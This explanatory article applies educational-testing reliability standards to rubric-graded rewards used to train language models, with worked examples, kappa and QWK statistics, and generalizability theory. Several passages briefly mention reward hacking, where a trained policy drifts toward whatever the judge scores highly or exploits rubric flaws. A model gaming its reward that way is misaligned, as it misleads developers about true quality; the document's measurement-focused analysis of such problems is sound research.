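# Psychometric reliability of rubric-graded rewards used to train language models

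## What is a rubric-graded reward?

A rubric-graded reward is a number used to train a language model, called the policy. A second model, the judge, marks each of the policy's responses against a rubric, which is a list of written requirements, or criteria. A formula then combines the marks into the reward, and training makes the policy more likely to write responses like those that received high rewards. This kind of rubric is called analytic because each criterion gets its own mark, whereas a holistic rubric yields a single overall grade. Developers use rubric-graded rewards for tasks that have no answer key, such as giving medical advice or writing a research report.

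Training with rubric-graded rewards is a form of reinforcement learning, which needs a score for every response. In mathematics and programming, a computer can produce the score by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the code against tests. These are called verifiable rewards. Elsewhere, the usual source has been a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between responses. In the OpenAI research post *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) write that such a network can pick up labelling artifacts and unintended biases, and that its developers do not fully understand what it rewards. With a rubric, anyone can at least read the criteria, dispute one of them, and check a mark against the response.

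By 2026 the practice is common. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists nineteen methods for text, software agents, images and audio. Developers of large models use it too. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model of that name, describes a judge that grades the model's research reports by marking rubric requirements as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. People also grade AI output with rubrics. Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor, which recruits specialists to train AI systems, says it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025. The contractors use detailed rubrics to grade AI systems on tasks such as writing a financial memo or drafting a legal brief.

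### From a prompt to a number

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out a version of the method whose parts are easy to follow. One round of training goes like this:

1. A prompt comes from the training set. Gunjal and colleagues built two sets of about 20,000 prompts each, one medical and one scientific.
2. The prompt has its own rubric. A language model (GPT-4o for medicine, o3-mini for science) wrote it in advance from a reference answer. The instructions asked for 7 to 20 criteria, and the average came to 7.5.
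3. The policy, here the seven-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B, writes 16 responses to the prompt. These form a rollout group.
4. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, reads each response and returns a verdict on each criterion: met or not met.
5. A formula combines the verdicts on a response into a reward between 0 and 1.
6. The training algorithm compares the 16 rewards and adjusts the policy.

One medical prompt from the set is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severe metabolic acidosis should receive in the first four hours. Its rubric has seven criteria. To meet one, the response must clearly recommend about 150 milliequivalents. To meet another, it must explain why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first. It can also earn credit on a minor criterion by interpreting the patient's base deficit.

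The formula in step 5 is a weighted average:

$$r(x,\hat y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,\hat y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $\hat y$ the response, $k$ the number of criteria, $w_j$ the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ the verdict on that criterion (1 if met, 0 if not). Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between a prompt with seven criteria and one with fifteen. A verifiable reward is the special case with a single criterion, "the answer is correct", and a weight of 1.

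A criterion's weight depends on its category. The model that writes the rubric marks each criterion as Essential (critical facts and safety checks), Important (key reasoning and completeness), Optional (helpful extras) or Pitfall (common mistakes). Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by hand at 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. They phrase a pitfall as something to avoid, for example "The response avoids misinformation", so a response earns the 0.9 by avoiding the mistake.

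That phrasing needs care, because the rubric writer also attaches a negative number to every pitfall. In the bicarbonate rubric the pitfall has a weight of −1 and describes a fault: the response does not mention the risks of overcorrection. A chemistry rubric in the same paper also gives its pitfall −1, but the text describes a virtue, that the answer must not make a certain false assumption. A plain sum of those numbers would fine a response for getting the chemistry right. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula that accepts negative weights, as long as they belong to criteria that describe faults:

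$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

The judge's verdict is $g_k$, and a response earns credit when the judge finds a fault absent. "Advises waiting" weighted −0.9 thus produces the same reward as "avoids advising waiting" weighted 0.9, if the judge answers the two wordings consistently.

### An example: the baby with a fever

Suppose a parent writes that a six-week-old baby has a fever and asks what to do. At that age a fever can be the only early sign of a serious infection, and the baby needs a doctor at once. The policy writes four responses, A to D, and the judge returns these verdicts:

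| Criterion | Category | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1: says to seek urgent care now | Essential | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C2: explains why the baby's age matters | Important | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C3: lists danger signs | Important | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C4: gives comfort advice | Optional | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C5: avoids advising to wait and see | Pitfall | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
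| **Reward** | | | **0.53** | **0.72** | **0.92** | **0.28** |

The weights add up to 3.6. Response A tells the parent to go to urgent care and adds little else, so it earns 1.0 for C1 and 0.9 for C5, giving a reward of 1.9/3.6, or 0.53. Response B is informative but doesn't tell the parent to go. Response C lacks only the comfort advice. Response D lists danger signs and explains how to keep the baby comfortable, but recommends waiting. The mean of the four rewards is 0.61.

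An empty response would score 0.25 on this rubric because it doesn't advise waiting. D, which could do real harm, scores 0.03 higher.

### Explicit and implicit aggregation

The table shows explicit aggregation, in which the judge assesses each criterion separately and a formula combines the results. Gunjal and colleagues also tried implicit aggregation, which gave stronger results in their experiments. Here the judge receives the whole rubric, including the category labels, and returns one rating from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to between 0 and 1. The judge is prompted to consider the criteria "holistically" and to give a lower score to a response that violates several of them. The calculation uses no numerical weights, so the judge determines how much labels such as "Essential" and "Optional" affect the rating.

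Implicit aggregation is holistic grading by a judge who can consult an analytic rubric, and it is harder to check than explicit aggregation. If two judges disagree about response A under explicit aggregation, a reader can see from their verdicts which criterion they dispute. Under implicit aggregation, one judge might give A an 8 because it contains the most important advice, and another might give it a 3 because it meets so few of the criteria, but a reader couldn't learn those reasons from the two scores.

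Some systems mix the procedures. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which reuses the science prompts of Gunjal and colleagues, gives the judge the whole rubric at once but has it return a separate verdict for each criterion. The reward is then calculated from these verdicts, as in the explicit form, but the judge sees all the other criteria when it reaches each verdict.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, distinguishes "analytic" rubrics, which score several dimensions of quality, from "atomic" rubrics, in which each criterion is a minimal yes-or-no proposition. The fever rubric is atomic by this definition, but it is also analytic in the broader and older sense, since each criterion gets its own mark.

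### How the rewards change the policy

Gunjal and colleagues update the policy with group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. So do many others: nine of the nineteen methods that Shan and Shao tabulate use GRPO or an extension of it. An older algorithm, PPO, trains an additional network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without a critic and takes the average of the rollout group as its yardstick. For response $i$ with reward $r_i$ it computes an advantage:

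$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)+\delta}$$

$G$ is the number of responses in the group, and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A response that scores above its group's mean has a positive advantage. The update makes a response's words more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Two further terms keep each update small and the policy near its starting point.

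In the fever example, the standard deviation is 0.24, and the advantages are −0.35 for A, 0.47 for B, 1.29 for C and −1.41 for D. This standard deviation uses the sum of squared deviations divided by four, the size of the group. Some software divides by three instead, which reduces C's advantage to 1.12. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of these algorithms, lists this choice among the things that affect the estimate, along with group size and the diversity of the rewards. With 16 responses, the difference between the two methods falls to about 3%.

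Every word of a response gets the same advantage. The update doesn't include the verdicts, so the policy can't learn from it alone that C got its credit for urging immediate care and lost a little for omitting comfort advice. It has to learn that from many comparisons. The advantages depend only on reward differences within the group. If all four responses had scored 0.92, or all four 0.28, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt.

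Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts whose responses score nearly alike, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). If three responses in a group of four meet all five criteria and the fourth omits only the comfort advice, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.92, and the fourth gets an advantage of −1.73. That is a heavier penalty than D received for telling the parent to wait. If the fourth response instead omitted only the call for urgent care, its reward would drop to 0.72, but its advantage would still be −1.73 because the division cancels out the size of the gap. Some variants of GRPO therefore skip the division. According to the textbook, this weakens the signal from hard questions that the policy almost always gets wrong, where the rare success may be worth learning from.

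This property is awkward for measurement specialists because a single mistaken verdict on a trivial criterion can have a large effect if the rest of the group is unanimous.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the extent to which scores would stay the same if equivalent judges, occasions or criteria replaced the ones in use. Suppose a second judge grades the four responses and agrees with the first on 19 of the 20 verdicts (95%). They differ only on C3 for response C, where the second judge finds the list of danger signs too short. C's reward falls from 0.92 to 0.72, the same as B's. This also changes the group's mean and standard deviation, so B's advantage rises from 0.47 to 0.87, although both judges gave B identical verdicts. Despite the high agreement, the policy would learn from the second judge that B and C are equally good.

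The reward may also change when the same judge grades a response twice, or when another author writes a different set of five criteria for the same prompt. A reward can be stable under one kind of change but not another.

Validity is the extent to which the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the intended quality. A fifth response that met all five criteria but also recommended aspirin, which doctors warn against giving to children, would earn 1.00. That reward would be wrong even if every judge agreed on every verdict and gave the same verdicts a week later, because no criterion mentions medicines. The four original responses also show a validity problem. B outranks A without ever telling the parent to seek care, because of how the formula combines correct verdicts. High reliability therefore does not guarantee validity, but low reliability does limit it, because a score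 that changes with the choice of judge cannot track quality closely.

Mahmoud and colleagues make a similar distinction in their experiments. To find the judge's errors, they compare its verdicts with those of three stronger models on the same responses and the same rubric. To find flaws in the rubric, they compare rubric-based grades with overall assessments by strong judges given no rubric. The first comparison is close to a reliability study, though it would miss errors that all four models share.

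Evidence from outside the rubric can also bear on validity. Chen and colleagues report that criteria about users' trust predicted how often people became customers, while criteria about technical capability did not. Even if a judge applied the technical criteria perfectly, the total score would still be of little use for predicting that outcome.

### The judge as a rater

These concepts come from educational testing, and so does the rubric, as Chen and colleagues note. The prompt corresponds to the exam question, the responses to the examinees' scripts, and the judge to the rater, who scores each script criterion by criterion. Raters of essays differ in strictness, overlook things, let one impression influence another, and interpret the same sentence of a rubric in different ways. None of these problems depends on the rater being human, so the methods that testing organisations developed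 to detect them should also work for judges.

Unlike most examinees, the policy changes repeatedly in response to the same judge's scores. Each update during training moves it towards whatever the judge scores highly, whether or not the high score is deserved. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that the rubric can also become easier to exploit as the policy adapts. This makes any reliability figure from before training less informative. When choosing their judges, for instance, they measured agreement on responses from the untrained policy, but training soon changes how the policy writes.

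## What does educational measurement require of an analytic rubric?

Testing organisations in the United States follow the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), the American Educational Research Association (AERA) and the American Psychological Association (APA) have published jointly since 1966. The current edition dates from 2014, and AERA (2021) announced its release as a free download. A revision is under way. The book covers tests ranging from personality tests to school exams, and several of its standards apply to work that raters score by judgment.

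### Rules for criteria, raters and scores

Under Standard 4.18, test developers should present scoring criteria clearly and in enough detail for raters to score as accurately as possible. The negatively weighted pitfall criteria in Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics would not meet this standard, because some describe a fault and others a virtue.

Under Standard 4.20, developers should specify how they select, train, qualify and monitor raters. The training materials should include sample responses for each level of the rubric, and the monitoring should look for drift, a change over time in how raters apply it. The testing organisation ETS goes further with some of its exams, requiring raters to pass a certification test every time they score, according to its *Fair, unbiased and accurate scoring*. Subject experts are not exempt. ETS (2010) explains that "content knowledge alone is not sufficient",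 because a rater also has to learn the scoring procedure for the particular question. By the same reasoning, a language model's high marks on medical exams are not evidence that it can apply a medical rubric.

*Establishing Standards of Best Practice in Automated Scoring* (Wood, Yao and colleagues, 2021) quotes Standard 4.19 on computer scoring, under which developers should document what responses at each score level look like and the theoretical and empirical grounds for the algorithm.

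Under Standard 2.7, when scoring involves subjective judgment, developers should report both how well raters agree and how consistently each examinee performs. Two raters may agree perfectly about an essay by a student who would have written a much better one on another topic. The three associations also warn of the halo effect, in which a rater's good impression of one quality on a rubric can raise the scores for the others when those qualities tend to go together.

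Standard 2.3 calls for a separate reliability estimate for every total or subscore that people will interpret, since a reliable total can contain unreliable parts. Standard 2.4 extends this to any difference between two scores that people will interpret, because the difference can be much less reliable than either score. Under Standard 1.14, developers who combine subscores should state how they do it, such as by weighting or simple addition, and give their reasons. Gunjal and colleagues state their weights. A justification would also have to explain why two Important criteria (0.7 each) should together outweigh an Essential one (1.0). That weighting is part of the reason response B beat response A in the fever example.

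None of these standards sets a minimum reliability coefficient. The associations leave that to professional judgment, but expect more reliability where a score leads to a serious decision that is hard to reverse. They object to developers who simply call a test "reliable". A coefficient needs to come with a description of who did the scoring, what work they scored and which sources of error the study let vary.

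### What makes raters agree

Jonsson and Svingby (2007) reviewed 75 empirical studies of scoring rubrics and concluded that rubrics can make the scoring of complex work more reliable, especially when the rubric is analytic, specific to the topic, and supplemented with exemplars (sample responses with known scores) or rater training. They did not find that using a rubric makes judgments valid. Reddy and Andrade (2010), in *A review of rubric use in higher education*, likewise found that rubrics can lead raters to interpret students' work in fairly similar ways, and called for more attention to validity and reliability.

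HEQCO (2020), a guide from an Ontario higher education agency, draws on Jonsson and Svingby for practical advice. Analytic rubrics are often more accurate for conclusions about individuals, while holistic rubrics are thought to be easier and cheaper for large-scale assessments of whole populations. GRPO depends on distinguishing individual responses, so this advice favors an analytic rubric.

The rubrics that developers write for single prompts are already analytic and topic-specific. Developers can also add graded examples to the judge's instructions, as a counterpart to exemplars. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this on students' answers to college chemistry questions. With five graded examples, the judge's accuracy rose from 78.0% to 80.7% of 819 verdicts. The examples corrected 54 verdicts but made 32 correct ones wrong, a modest gain that falls far short of qualifying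 the judge.

### Percent agreement, kappa and macro-F1

Percent agreement is the share of verdicts on which two raters coincide. It flatters raters when one verdict is much more common than the other, because they would then coincide often even if they ignored the responses. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater kept their own proportion of "met" verdicts but assigned them at random. If both raters give a "met" verdict in a proportion $m$ of cases, then $p_e=m^2+(1-m)^2$.

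Suppose two raters agree on 78 of 100 verdicts. If each says "met" half the time, $p_e$ is 0.50 and kappa is 0.28/0.50, or 0.56. If each says "met" 85% of the time, $p_e$ rises to 0.745 and kappa falls to 0.035/0.255, or 0.14. The table shows the counts for both cases and for a third in which the second rater accepts everything.

| | Both say "met" 50% of the time | Both say "met" 85% of the time | Second rater always says "met" |
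|---|---|---|---|
| Both say met | 39 | 74 | 85 |
| Both say not met | 39 | 4 | 0 |
| Only the first says met | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Only the second says met | 11 | 11 | 15 |
| **Percent agreement** | 78% | 78% | 85% |
| **Cohen's kappa** | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| **Macro-F1** | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.46 |

When each rater marks 85% as "met", each finds 15 failures, but they agree on only four of them. The rater who accepts everything has the highest percent agreement but a kappa of zero. Two LLM judges that Rao and Callison-Burch ran on the same research reports had 78.5% agreement and a kappa of 0.53, close to the values in the first column.

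Kappa depends on the proportion of responses that meet the criterion as well as on the rater's skill. For example, a judge might correctly identify 78% of the responses that meet a criterion and 78% of those that don't. Its kappa against gold verdicts would be 0.56 if half the responses met the criterion and 0.39 if 85% did. A kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the proportion of "met" verdicts, and kappas from different sets of responses are not directly comparable.

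Macro-F1 requires gold verdicts. For each of the two verdicts, F1 is

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

where $TP$ counts the times the judge correctly gave that verdict, $FP$ the times it gave the verdict wrongly, and $FN$ the times it should have given the verdict but didn't. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two values, so the rare verdict counts for as much as the common one. If the first rater in the table supplies the gold verdicts, the middle column has an F1 of 0.87 for "met" and 0.27 for "not met". Those two numbers locate the fault, which kappa can't do: the judge is poor at recognising failures.

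But macro-F1 doesn't correct for chance, as the 0.46 in the last column shows, and it treats false accepts and false rejects alike. For training, it is better to have the two error rates as well. In the middle column, the judge wrongly accepts 11 of the 15 responses that fail the criterion (73%) and wrongly rejects 11 of the 85 that meet it (13%). If the criterion were "says to seek urgent care now", nearly three quarters of the responses that leave out this advice would get credit for it.

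### Quadratic weighted kappa

Ordinary kappa counts every disagreement as equally bad. That suits a choice between met and not met, but on a 1-to-10 scale a 7 against an 8 is a smaller matter than a 2 against a 9. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) penalises each disagreement by the square of its size:

$$\kappa_w=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of responses that the first rater scored $i$ and the second scored $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. The formula reduces to ordinary kappa when there are only two verdicts, so it matters for graded criteria, such as those with a "partially satisfied" level, and for ratings of the whole response.

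QWK penalizes small disagreements only lightly, so it can be high even when the raters hardly ever give the same score. Suppose that one rater's scores have a standard deviation of 2 and another rater always gives one point less. The average squared disagreement is 1, compared with 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 expected by chance. QWK is therefore 1 − 1/9, or 0.89, even though exact agreement is zero. Wood and colleagues quote a testing contractor, McGraw-Hill Education CTB, that found a milder form of this problem with automated scoring engines. The engines' scores were often one point away from the human score, so the contractor also tracked exact agreement.

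### Thresholds for automated scoring

The usual numerical limits for machine scores come from ETS. Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, compared machine scores with human scores on the same responses, and Wood and colleagues list the thresholds:

- QWK between machine and human scores should be at least 0.70.
- It should be no more than 0.10 below the QWK between two human raters.
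- The standardized mean difference should lie between −0.15 and 0.15. This is the machine's average score minus the human average, divided by the standard deviation of the scores.
- For subgroups of examinees, the limit on the standardized mean difference tightens to 0.10.

These limits are widely used. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) explain the rationale for 0.70 in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*: at that value, the scoring model accounts for roughly half the variance in scores (0.70 squared is 0.49). This threshold is a convention, and not a very demanding one. The Texas Education Agency (2024) used QWK, the standardized mean difference and exact agreement to study its hybrid of machine and human scoring.

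A weakness of the 0.70 rule is that human scores contain errors too, so even a perfect machine would sometimes disagree with them. Casabianca and colleagues give the relation for correlations. If $M$ is the machine's score, $T$ the average that a response would get over very many human ratings, and $H_1$ and $H_2$ two single ratings, then

$$\operatorname{Cor}(M,H)=\operatorname{Cor}(M,T)\,\sqrt{\operatorname{Cor}(H_1,H_2)}$$

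If two experts' ratings correlate at 0.49, a machine that predicted $T$ perfectly would correlate with either expert at only 0.70. If the experts' ratings correlate less than that, no judge could reach 0.70 and pass on this measure. The comparison with human agreement is fairer in such cases, but a poor judge can also pass it because the experts were poor too.

Casabianca and colleagues therefore studied an alternative, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error, which measures how well the machine predicts $T$ instead of a single rating. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the machine does no better than giving every response the average score. This measure can disagree sharply with the older statistics. One test question had a QWK of 0.86 and a standardized mean difference of 0.01, both well within the limits, but scored only 0.25 on the new measure. However, estimating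 it requires several human ratings for at least a sample of the responses.

Williamson and colleagues wrote their guidelines for machines that complement human raters in high-stakes tests, where a response can go to another person if the two scores differ widely. In GRPO, the judge usually grades alone. Passing the thresholds therefore doesn't show that a judge is good enough for training, though failing them badly is a warning sign.

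### What changes when the score trains a model

A school test reports an absolute score for a person, while GRPO uses only the differences among responses to one prompt. According to the Standards, an error that is the same for everyone affects an absolute interpretation of scores but not a relative one.

The limit on differences in severity is the clearest example of a requirement that can be relaxed for training. If a judge turns every reward $r$ in a rollout group into $a+br$, with $b$ positive, the group's mean and standard deviation change to match and every advantage stays the same (apart from the effect of the tiny constant $\delta$). The rater who always gives one point less has a standardized mean difference of −0.5, more than three times the limit for a school test, but would train the policy in exactly the same way as the other rater. This holds only if severity changes all the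 rewards by the same formula and one judge grades the whole group. A strict judge of separate criteria turns some "met" verdicts into "not met", usually for borderline responses, so some rewards fall and others don't. In the fever example, the second judge was stricter about danger signs, and only response C lost reward. If different judges graded A and B, the difference in their severity would also affect how the two responses compare.

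The subgroup limit, by contrast, becomes more important. Responses to one prompt differ in length, tone and format, though they don't come from different populations of examinees. A judge that is slightly lenient towards long answers distorts the comparisons GRPO depends on, even if its average matches the experts' average. Testing organisations know this problem from essay scoring. An engine that relied mainly on word count would encourage students to write more words instead of writing better, as a passage quoted by Wood and colleagues points out.

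Reliability across the whole training set has to be higher than it might seem, because that figure can overstate reliability among responses to the same prompt. If the rewards have an overall reliability of 0.90, 90% of their variance reflects real differences in quality and 10% is judging error. If 70 of those 90 percentage points arise because some prompts are easier than others, only 20 are left for differences among responses to the same prompt, against the same 10 points of error. Reliability within rollout groups is then 20/30, or 0.67. The Standards likewise warn that a coefficient calculated across several school grades overstates reliability within a grade, because older children score higher.

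The reliability of each criterion matters, even though the policy is trained only on the total score. If a rubric has five criteria and all the responses in a group get the same verdicts on four of them, the fifth determines the whole ranking, and the reward is then only as reliable as the verdicts on that criterion. An average kappa over all five criteria could hide poor agreement on the fifth.

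Monitoring must also be stricter. Human raters mainly raise concerns about fatigue and gradual changes in standards. A judge with fixed weights has neither problem, but if it is rented through an online service, the provider may replace it. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, compared older and newer versions of essay-grading models and found a shift in severity in all five comparisons. Re-scoring a fixed set of 20 essays would have caught four of the five shifts. A fixed set can't detect changes in how the policy writes, so monitoring also requires gold verdicts on fresh responses at intervals during training. As the policy improves and most responses meet a criterion, failures become rare, and percent agreement becomes a weaker measure of whether the judge can find them.

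Each score matters less in training than in an exam, which is a reason for developers to accept noisier individual scores than an exam board could. A single score may decide an examinee's university place, whereas a training run makes many small updates, and later ones can undo the effect of a random error. This tolerance shouldn't extend to errors that always favour the same kind of response, because they don't cancel out.

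The half of Standard 2.7 that concerns consistency within an examinee has no counterpart in rubric-graded rewards. If a student writes a good essay on Monday and a bad one on Tuesday, the difference counts as error in a test of writing ability, because the score is supposed to describe the student. A reward describes a single response, and GRPO learns from the variation among responses.

Educational testing has no close equivalent to a policy that continually adjusts to its judge. The nearest is coaching, covered by Standard 1.7, which says that test developers who claim practice barely affects scores should document how much it does. Scores are supposed to rise when a model is trained on a rubric-graded reward, so the reward's developer would also have to show whether quality rises with them.

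### Requirements for a rubric-graded reward

| Requirement in testing | Form it takes for a rubric-graded reward | Compared with a school test |
|---|---|---|
| Clear scoring criteria (Standard 4.18) | Each criterion has one plain reading, and its sign and weight match its wording | Same |
| Trained and qualified raters (4.20) | The judge passes a test against gold verdicts on the same kind of rubric before training starts | Same |
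| Agreement between raters (2.7) | Kappa for each criterion, with the proportion of "met" verdicts and the rates of false accepts and false rejects | Stricter |
| Agreement with experts (Williamson and colleagues: QWK of at least 0.70, and at most 0.10 below human agreement) | The same limits as a minimum, checked among responses to the same prompt | Stricter |
| Similar average scores (Williamson and colleagues: within 0.15 standard deviations) | One judge for the whole rollout group; a uniform shift is harmless | Looser |
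| Similar average scores for subgroups (within 0.10) | No extra leniency towards long, confident or neatly formatted responses | Stricter |
| Reliable subscores and differences (2.3, 2.4) | Reliable reward differences within a rollout group, including groups that one criterion decides | Stricter |
| Justified weights (1.14) | A stated reason for the weights and for the way they combine | Same |
| Monitoring for drift (4.20) | A fixed set of responses to detect changes in the judge, and fresh gold verdicts on the current policy's responses | Stricter |
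| Consistent performance by the examinee (2.7) | None | No counterpart |

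## Which statistics measure the reliability of the judge?

A reliability coefficient estimates how much of the variance in a set of scores comes from real differences rather than error. The measured error includes only the effects of facets that researchers varied, such as the judge, the wording of its instructions or the occasion. If one judge scores each response once, following one wording, researchers can't estimate how much the scores depend on any of these facets. If the same judge scores each response five times, they can estimate how much its scores change between calls, but not whether another judge would agree.

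*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) tested three statistics from educational testing and found that none of them measures the judge's reliability. All three can be calculated from the marks that every training run produces as a by-product, because they need only one set of marks and no gold verdicts.

### KR-20

Zhu assembled 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question has ten criteria and ten statements that would meet them, and each answer contains a random selection of those statements. Where a statement is missing, the answer often has a distractor, a sentence that makes a different claim about the same sub-topic. One distractor, in an answer about refrigerators, wrongly says that evaporation releases heat into the interior. Because Zhu built the answers from known parts, the gold verdicts contain no errors. The judge, Claude Haiku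 4.5, returned usable output for 180 answers, and 4.72% of its verdicts on them were wrong.

The first statistic, the Kuder-Richardson coefficient or KR-20, shows whether the criteria rank answers consistently. It is high when answers that meet one criterion tend to meet the others too:

$$\text{KR-20}=\frac{K}{K-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

$K$ is the number of criteria, $p_j$ the share of answers that meet criterion $j$, and $s^2$ the variance of the total scores. KR-20 was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on the gold verdicts. A perfect judge would therefore have had almost the same "reliability" as this one, which gets about one verdict in twenty wrong.

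That value comes from the way Zhu built the answers. They meet about 55% of the criteria, so the sum in the formula is about 2.47. The gold totals have a variance of 4.67, and together these two numbers give a KR-20 of about 0.52. The judge's coefficient was close to the gold one partly by luck. Independent errors at the judge's rates would have lowered the coefficient to 0.47 on average, but the judge's errors clustered within answers, which raised it again.

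Zhu then simulated a judge with the same 4.72% error rate and changed only how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20 rose from 0.01, when all the answers had the same expected quality, to 0.68, when they ranged from very poor to very good. Two simulations gave nearly equal coefficients, 0.451 and 0.457, although the judge made twice as many errors in the second. A developer therefore could not distinguish those two judges by the coefficient alone.

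### Pass marks and error rates

The other two statistics apply when a response must meet some minimum number of criteria to pass. The dependability index is the average squared distance of true scores from the pass mark, divided by the same average for observed scores. It lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the pass mark, but it is not the probability of a correct decision. Livingston-Lewis accuracy is a probability, but it treats the ten criteria as a sample from a larger pool and estimates how often the result on these ten would match the result on the whole pool.

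| Criteria needed to pass | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's decisions that match gold | 0.961 | 0.928 | 0.900 | 0.917 |
| Dependability index, judge's verdicts | 0.741 | 0.600 | 0.516 | 0.608 |
| Dependability index, gold verdicts | 0.676 | 0.543 | 0.541 | 0.673 |
| Livingston-Lewis accuracy, judge's verdicts | 0.882 | 0.812 | 0.759 | 0.750 |
| Livingston-Lewis accuracy, gold verdicts | 0.846 | 0.781 | 0.750 | 0.769 |

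Gold verdicts, which are correct by construction, score poorly on both statistics. An exam board can use Livingston-Lewis accuracy to estimate whether a candidate would also pass with different questions, but the statistic doesn't measure whether the judge applied these ten criteria correctly.

The false-accept and false-reject rates measure how reliable the judge is. Zhu's judge accepted 10.4% of the statements that were absent from the answers (95% interval 5.5% to 15.5%) and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. For example, it credited an answer about refrigerators with describing an expansion valve that the answer never mentions. Five of the 130 criteria accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so a developer could start by rewriting those five.

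These rates also help predict how the judge's errors will affect training. If false accepts were spread evenly across criteria, an answer that met three criteria would gain about 0.7 of a point on average, and one that met nine would gain 0.1. The gap between them would shrink from 6 points to 5.4, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel this uniform shrinkage. Errors concentrated on a few criteria are more harmful because they raise the scores only of responses that fail those criteria.

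The error rate on real responses is probably higher than 4.72%, because Zhu's answers repeat the same standard sentences word for word, which makes them easy to check. The rate on these answers would itself be 18.3% if all the verdicts on the 30 answers without usable output counted as errors. Zhu recommends reporting any coefficient beside its value on the gold verdicts, so that readers can see how much of the coefficient comes from the answers.

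### Generalizability theory

Without gold verdicts, researchers can still learn about the judge by varying the conditions of judging. Generalizability theory is the standard method for separating the resulting sources of error. For a rubric-graded reward, it works like this:

1. Choose what the scores are meant to distinguish. Here that is the responses to one prompt.
2. Choose the facets, such as judges, criteria and occasions. In the fullest design, every judge marks every response on every criterion on at least two occasions.
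3. Estimate how much variance comes from each source and each combination of sources, usually by analysis of variance. This step is the generalizability study, or G study.
4. Use the estimates to project the reliability of other designs, such as one with three judges. This is the decision study, or D study.

The third step produces these variance components:

| Source of variance | What it means | Effect when one judge grades the whole group with one rubric |
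|---|---|---|
| Responses | Some responses are better than others | The signal |
| Judges | Some judges are stricter | Cancels |
| Criteria | Some criteria are harder to meet | Cancels |
| Occasions | Scores are lower across the board on some occasions | Cancels if the whole group shares the occasion |
| Judges × criteria | A judge is strict about one criterion with every response | Cancels |
| Responses × judges | Judges rank the responses differently | Error |
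| Responses × criteria | Responses have different strengths | Error only if the choice of criteria is in question |
| Responses × occasions | Some responses do better on one occasion than another | Error |
| Three-way combinations and the remainder | For example, one judge misreads one criterion in one response | Error if responses are involved |

For comparisons among responses, only components that involve responses count as error. If a reward is the plain average over $n_j$ judges, $n_c$ criteria and $n_o$ occasions, its error variance is

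$$\sigma^2_\delta=\frac{\sigma^2_{rj}}{n_j}+\frac{\sigma^2_{rc}}{n_c}+\frac{\sigma^2_{ro}}{n_o}+\frac{\sigma^2_{rjc}}{n_jn_c}+\frac{\sigma^2_{rjo}}{n_jn_o}+\frac{\sigma^2_{rco}}{n_cn_o}+\frac{\sigma^2_{rjco,e}}{n_jn_cn_o}$$

The subscripts name the sources of variance ($r$ for responses, $j$ for judges, $c$ for criteria, $o$ for occasions), and $e$ marks the unexplained variance. The reliability, or generalizability coefficient, is $\sigma^2_r/(\sigma^2_r+\sigma^2_\delta)$. If the question is only how well the judge applies a given rubric, the criteria are fixed, so $\sigma^2_{rc}/n_c$ moves from the error variance $\sigma^2_\delta$ to the true variance.

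When only the number of judgments changes, the projection has a simpler form. If one judgment has reliability $\rho_1$, the average of $k$ judgments with independent errors has

$$\rho_k=\frac{k\,\rho_1}{1+(k-1)\,\rho_1}$$

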